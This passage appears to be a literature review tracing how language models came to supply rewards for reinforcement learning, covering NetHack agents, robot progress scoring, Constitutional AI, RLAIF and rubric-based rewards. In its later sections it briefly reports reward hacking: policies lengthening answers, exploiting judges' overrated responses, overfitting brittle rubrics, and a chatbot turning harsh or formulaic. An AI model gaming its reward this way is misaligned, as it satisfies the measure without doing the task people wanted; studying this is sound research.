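*Preference VLM* (2025) plots this reward along an expert's run. The reward follows the expert's progress only in part, and the paper calls it too coarse for fine manipulation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, CLIP solved only the pole-balancing task. Researchers were already using such similarities as rewards in 2022, so this family of rewards did not develop from the binary prompted reward.

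### Yes or no in NetHack

A closer test of binary labels against comparisons comes from Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. Their system, ONI, has Llama 3.1 8B label NetHack messages while the agent plays. They tried three kinds of reward:

- **Lookup:** the language model labels each message "helpful" or "unhelpful" for progress in the game, and a table stores the answer. A helpful message earns 1. Unhelpful and unlabelled messages earn 0.
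- **Classifier:** a small network learns to predict the same binary labels, so it can also reward messages that the language model never read.
- **Ranking:** the language model compares pairs of messages, and a network learns a reward from the preferences, as in Motif.

Each agent trained for 2 billion steps, with five random seeds per method. In one typical setup, the language model labelled about 810,000 messages during the 19–20 hours of training, at most about 0.04% of what the agent observed. Motif had needed another billion steps beforehand to collect messages, using agents that learned from the game score.

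Binary labels worked well. The classifier matched Motif on the game score and on two tasks that required reaching staircases deeper in the dungeon, and did worse only on the Oracle task. The lookup table often did nearly as well. Ranking gave no significant gain over the classifier. When the agents trained without reward from the game, ranking produced the highest experience level, but the classifier did best on dungeon depth, gold and the number of places explored.

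Ranking had fewer labels to learn from because the language model has to process two messages for each label. Having fewer labels probably doesn't explain the result, since labelling with four graphics processors instead of one made no significant difference on the two tasks tested.

Zheng and colleagues suggest instead that their agents saw only the early game, where the same few messages keep appearing. They expect ranking to help more when messages vary. A binary label also can't distinguish a few gold pieces from a rare artifact, which may matter more later in the game.

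These results weaken Motif's objection that direct scores can't guide exploration. ONI's binary labels did guide it, because they marked whether an event was helpful rather than whether the task was complete. The choice of question seems to matter at least as much as whether the model answers with a label or a comparison.

ONI also differs from the 2023 method in that it judges single messages, usually adds its reward to the game's own, and targets general progress instead of a user's taste. Its results therefore provide little evidence about whether comparisons would train a more versatile or polite negotiator.

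The ONI paper cites Kwon and colleagues and explains that their kind of direct labelling was possible because the tasks needed relatively few observations. The documented source of ONI's binary prompt is Motif's comparison prompt, which Zheng and colleagues adapted. Two of them, Mikael Henaff and Amy Zhang, had also worked on Motif. The binary prompt includes labelled examples with short reasons, much like Kwon and colleagues' prompts for DealOrNoDeal, but the similarity alone does not show that it drew on them.

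### The probability of "True"

Kwon and colleagues proposed using the likelihood of the language model's words as a non-binary reward. ONI partly tested this idea by using a classifier's probability as the reward instead of rounding it to 0 or 1, and the agents did about equally well. But these probabilities came from the small classifier rather than the language model, and late in training almost all of them were close to 0 or 1.

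*VLAW* (2026) takes the probability from the VLM itself but still turns it into a binary label. The VLM output "yes" too often when asked directly whether a robot had succeeded. Counting an attempt as a success only if "yes" had a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives.

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, come much closer to the 2023 proposal. Their prompt shows a VLM a video, states that the robot in it completes a given task, and asks whether the statement is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the next word is "True":

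r = log p("True" | video, task)

A probability of 90% gives −0.11, and 55% gives −0.60, so a confident answer earns more, as Kwon and colleagues had wanted.

To track progress, TOPReward repeats the question for longer and longer portions of the video. It then rescales the log probabilities so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If the probability goes from 1% to 10% to 60%, the progress scores are 0, 0.56 and 1. A failed attempt that only goes from 0.1% to 1% also ends at 1, so you can't tell from these rescaled scores whether the robot succeeded. Rescaling also requires the whole video, but the raw reward does not.

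The main baseline, GVL, shuffles a video's frames and has the VLM write a progress number for each one. Chen and colleagues scored both methods by how well their progress values followed the true frame order in successful videos, with 1 being a perfect match. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward averaged 0.947 on the team's own benchmark of more than 130 tasks. It also beat GVL on all 33 datasets in a second, public collection.

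With Gemini 2.5 Pro, GVL did better on 24 of those 33 datasets. The team attributes this to the chat format that Gemini's interface imposes on every prompt. This explanation is plausible, because adding a chat format to Qwen's prompt lowered its score from 0.945 to 0.500. The drop also shows how fragile the method is, since the question and the video had not changed.

Frame order is a weak test of a reward, because a reward that simply rose with time would get a perfect score. Pairing successful videos with the wrong instructions is a better test. This lowered the average raw reward from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to a drop in probability from roughly 19% to 0.6%. A yes-or-no answer with a 50% threshold would miss this difference, because both probabilities would count as no.

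The test most relevant to the 2023 proposal used 150 successful and 129 failed robot attempts. Chen and colleagues scored each attempt by combining the change in the "True" and "False" probabilities over the video with the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" for the whole video. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure.

| Method | Trained as a reward model? | Chance of ranking a success higher |
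|---|---|---|
| GVL, Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 0.728 |
| Robometer-4B | Yes | 0.930 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 0.939 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | No | 0.965 |

The team also used TOPReward to train a real robot arm on six tasks, with 50 human demonstrations for each. The robot imitated the demonstrations, giving more weight to the parts where the progress score rose. It did better than with plain imitation on all six tasks, scoring 10 out of 10 instead of 7 when placing a doll in a box. Some gains were small given that each task had only ten trials, such as 3 instead of 2 when putting a toy car in a box.

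The robot didn't learn by trial and error in any of these experiments, so it couldn't search for behaviour that makes "True" more probable without completing the task. The experiments therefore don't show how well the reward would resist hacking.

Despite the similarity, TOPReward does not cite Kwon and colleagues' paper among its 56 references. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on success detection by Yuqing Du and colleagues for the idea of asking a VLM whether a robot succeeded. They cite research on whether language models know when they are right, including a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, for the use of internal probabilities. TOPReward carries out the extension that Kwon and colleagues proposed, but judging by its references, the team seems to have arrived at it from other research.

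## Language models as judges of other language models

A parser had to turn a negotiation into text before GPT-3 could assess it. When the agent in training is a chatbot, its behaviour is already text, so a second language model, called an LLM judge, can read it directly. The judge receives a user's request, the chatbot's response and some criteria. Its answer becomes a numerical reward, and reinforcement learning makes responses with high rewards more likely.

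This is almost the training loop of Kwon and colleagues, except for who sets the criteria. In their pilot study, each user chose a negotiating style and decided which negotiations fitted it, whereas a chatbot's developer usually sets general criteria, such as being helpful and harmless, for everyone who uses it. A chatbot's behaviour is also harder to evaluate by other means, because no short program can check whether medical advice is sound. In the negotiation task, a few lines of code could check whether Alice repeated a proposal.

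### A separate origin at Anthropic

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a harmless chatbot without human labels for harmful responses. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles. A chatbot criticised and revised its own responses according to these principles, and the team fine-tuned a model on the revisions. This model then wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts, most of them designed to provoke harmful answers. For each pair, a language model answered a multiple-choice question about which response was better under a randomly drawn principle.

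These answers trained a preference model, whose scores became the reward. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, 135,296 comparisons in all.

The labels were the judge's probabilities for the two options, scaled to sum to 1. If the judge gives "(A)" a probability of 0.6 and "(B)" 0.2, the label is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Bai and colleagues found that this worked much better than labels of 1 and 0.

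"Reward Design with Language Models" and *Constitutional AI* were written at about the same time. The ICLR deadline for full papers was 28 September 2022 (ICLR, 2022), so Kwon and colleagues presumably submitted theirs about eleven weeks before *Constitutional AI* came out in mid-December. Their preprint didn't appear until the end of February 2023, but ICLR puts anonymous submissions online during review, so the Anthropic team could have seen the paper earlier. However, neither paper cites the other, and both cite an earlier 2022 Anthropic paper on training a chatbot with human feedback. The simplest explanation is that both teams knew that method and independently looked for a way to need less human feedback.

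### RLAIF and what it credits

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF*, asked whether a language model's preferences could replace human ones entirely. The name stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and the Google team credits the idea to Bai and colleagues. Their main task was to summarise Reddit posts, in three steps:

1. A large model, PaLM 2 L, compares pairs of summaries and gives a probability that each is the better one.
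2. A smaller reward model learns to predict these preferences.
3. The policy, also a small language model, trains on the reward model's scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

The second step is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. This keeps the number of queries to the large model low. The reward model came close to its full accuracy with about 5,000 labelled pairs, and reinforcement learning requires no further queries.

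Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained with AI feedback to those from the starting model 71% of the time. The figure was 73% for the model trained with human feedback, and raters were evenly split between the two trained models. Both wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which probably helped them. Correcting for length lowered the figures to 59% and 61%. In a test of harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of responses harmless with AI feedback, compared with 76% with human feedback.

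The reward model's accuracy was again a poor predictor of the final policy's quality. On summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels agreed with held-out human preferences 74.2% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 79.3%, but the two produced about equally good policies. Another reward model, trained on AI labels from a simpler prompt, reached 77.9% but produced a worse policy than the 74.2% model did. In DealOrNoDeal, the supervised model's labels for the versatile style had shown a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness.

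Lee and colleagues write that three works on generating rewards with language models, including the 2023 paper, "inspired" their investigation of whether such models could replace people in collecting preference labels. They credit these works for the general idea of model-generated rewards rather than for the yes-or-no prompt.

### A score during training

The first version of *RLAIF* mentioned that one could skip the reward model and use the judge's feedback directly, and left open how well this would work. A later version tested it under the name direct-RLAIF. The judge reads a post and a summary that the policy has just written, and rates the summary from 1 to 10. The reward uses the probability P(i) that the judge assigns to each possible score i:

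s(y | x) = Σᵢ i · P(i | y, x), for i from 1 to 10

Here x is the post and y is the summary. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, then s = 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. Lee and colleagues then rescale s to between −1 and 1, which gives about 0.36 in this example.

One reason to have a language model score summaries directly during reinforcement learning is that a distilled reward model can become outdated. The distilled model learns from summaries written before reinforcement learning began, and the policy's later summaries may look quite different. A language model judge applies its full abilities to the new summaries, but it must be queried for each one.

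Of the methods for training chatbots discussed here, direct-RLAIF is the closest match to the training loop in "Reward Design with Language Models". In both, a general-purpose model, instructed only through a prompt, supplies the reward while the agent trains. Direct-RLAIF also uses likelihoods to get a graded reward, as Kwon and colleagues had proposed. Lee and colleagues cite Kwon's paper in their discussion of related work, but not in the section that introduces direct-RLAIF. The citation was already in the first version of their paper, before the direct method had been tested. Kwon's paper may well have suggested the method, but Lee and colleagues credit it only with the broader inspiration.

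The experiment used the small PaLM 2 XS as the judge to save compute, and compared the result with a distilled version whose labels came from a judge of the same size.

| Comparison of summaries | Raters preferring the first | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-RLAIF vs starting model | 74% | 65% |
| Distilled RLAIF vs starting model | 68% | 59% |
| Direct-RLAIF vs distilled RLAIF | 60% | 56% |

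The direct version did better, but I don't think this shows that distillation caused the difference, because the distilled version also relied on comparisons, and PaLM 2 XS was bad at them. When Lee and colleagues showed it the same two summaries in both orders, it chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, nearly always the second. The large model did so in 18% of cases, and usually favoured the first.

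They correct for this position bias by asking in both orders and averaging the answers. If the judge gives whichever summary comes second a probability of 0.8, each summary averages 0.5. Averaging removes the bias but leaves a tie, from which the reward model learns little. Scoring one summary at a time avoids this bias, which could explain part of direct-RLAIF's advantage.

### Correct or incorrect

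Some recent judges return a binary verdict, as GPT-3 did in Kwon et al. (2023). Chen et al. (2025), a different team from the one behind TOPReward, used GPT-4o to reward a model for correct medical answers, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). Maths and programming often need no judge because a program can check the result. Medical answers are harder to check this way, since "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are equally correct but share no words.

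The medical judge's output has the same form as a binary prompted reward, but it assesses whether a diagnosis is correct, which doesn't depend on who is asking. Two users can reasonably disagree about whether a negotiator is polite. Liu and colleagues trace AI feedback from *Constitutional AI* to Lee and colleagues and then to the medical judge, without citing Kwon et al. (2023).

### Many small yes-or-no questions

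A single verdict works less well for a long answer that is partly right. A rubric splits the judgement into a list of criteria, and the judge usually marks each one as met or not. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write a rubric of 7–20 items for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. Each item was labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The rubrics then served as the reward for training smaller models.

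*RubricArmor* (2026) uses the simplest formula, the fraction of criteria that the response meets:

s(x, y) = (1/m) · Σᵢ v(x, y, cᵢ)

The rubric has m criteria, and v, the judge's verdict on criterion cᵢ, is either 1 or 0. With only one criterion, the reward is a single yes or no, as in "Reward Design with Language Models" (Kwon et al., 2023).

Suppose a user asks for a short email requesting a higher starting salary. The table shows an invented rubric and a judge's verdicts on two drafts.

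| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the salary requested | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives a reason for the request | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Thanks the employer for the offer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stays under 150 words | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward with equal weights** | | **0.50** | **0.75** |
| **Reward with the weights shown** | | **0.80** | **0.50** |

If the judge had to say whether each draft met all the criteria, both would get 0. The rubric gives them different rewards because the judge answers yes or no for each criterion separately. Which draft scores higher depends on how the criteria are weighted. With equal weights, the draft that never mentions a salary scores higher.

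*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses weights like these and adds two rules. A response with a pitfall loses its credit for everything else, as a draft of the email would if it insulted the employer and the rubric listed that as a pitfall. *V-Rubrics* also averages the rubric score with a binary reward for the correct final answer, so a well-presented wrong answer can't earn full marks.

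Partial credit matters because a common training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response gets 0, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that request. With partial credit from a rubric, the least bad response still scores above average and is reinforced.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to just adding up points. They treat the pattern of verdicts as evidence of the response's overall quality, using a statistical model from exam scoring in which questions differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. Across four test sets, a small model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on the hard criteria in two of those sets. The method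 can also select the most informative criteria, which reduces queries to the judge.

Judging by the citations, rubric rewards seem to have developed separately from the binary prompted reward of Kwon et al. (2023). *RubricArmor* and *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) both credit Gunjal and colleagues when they introduce rubric rewards, and neither cites the 2023 paper at that point. *V-Rubrics* also defines its reward without citing the 2023 paper. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, so the idea did not have to come from Kwon et al.

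### What a higher score means

*Autorubric* (2026) tested this kind of training using 402 requests with detailed instructions, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria written by experts. On the 81 requests held out from training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect responses rose from 21 to 30. Style and format improved most, while some factual criteria remained unmet. The experiment also used these 81 requests to choose which version of the model to keep, so the gain is probably a little overstated.

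The responses also became a third shorter, which is reassuring because chatbots often get undeserved rewards from a judge by writing more. Liu and colleagues explain why a judge can be accurate on average and still be a bad target for training. Training pushes the policy toward responses with high rewards, including those the judge overrates. As the policy changes, it also produces responses unlike those used to measure the judge's accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest averaging several reward models so that one model's mistake has less effect on the reward.

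Bai and colleagues saw this happen when they trained their chatbot for too long. It became too harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or comforted them with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The team rewrote some of the principles to discourage this, and found that using all 16 principles made the preference model more robust than using one.

Rubrics have a similar weakness. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as overfitting to a brittle rubric. A model trained on the salary rubric, for example, could learn to thank the employer in every email. The audio system partly addresses this by revising its rubrics as the model changes and discarding criteria that no longer distinguish between responses. In the salary example, this method would drop the criterion for thanking the employer once every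 draft met it.
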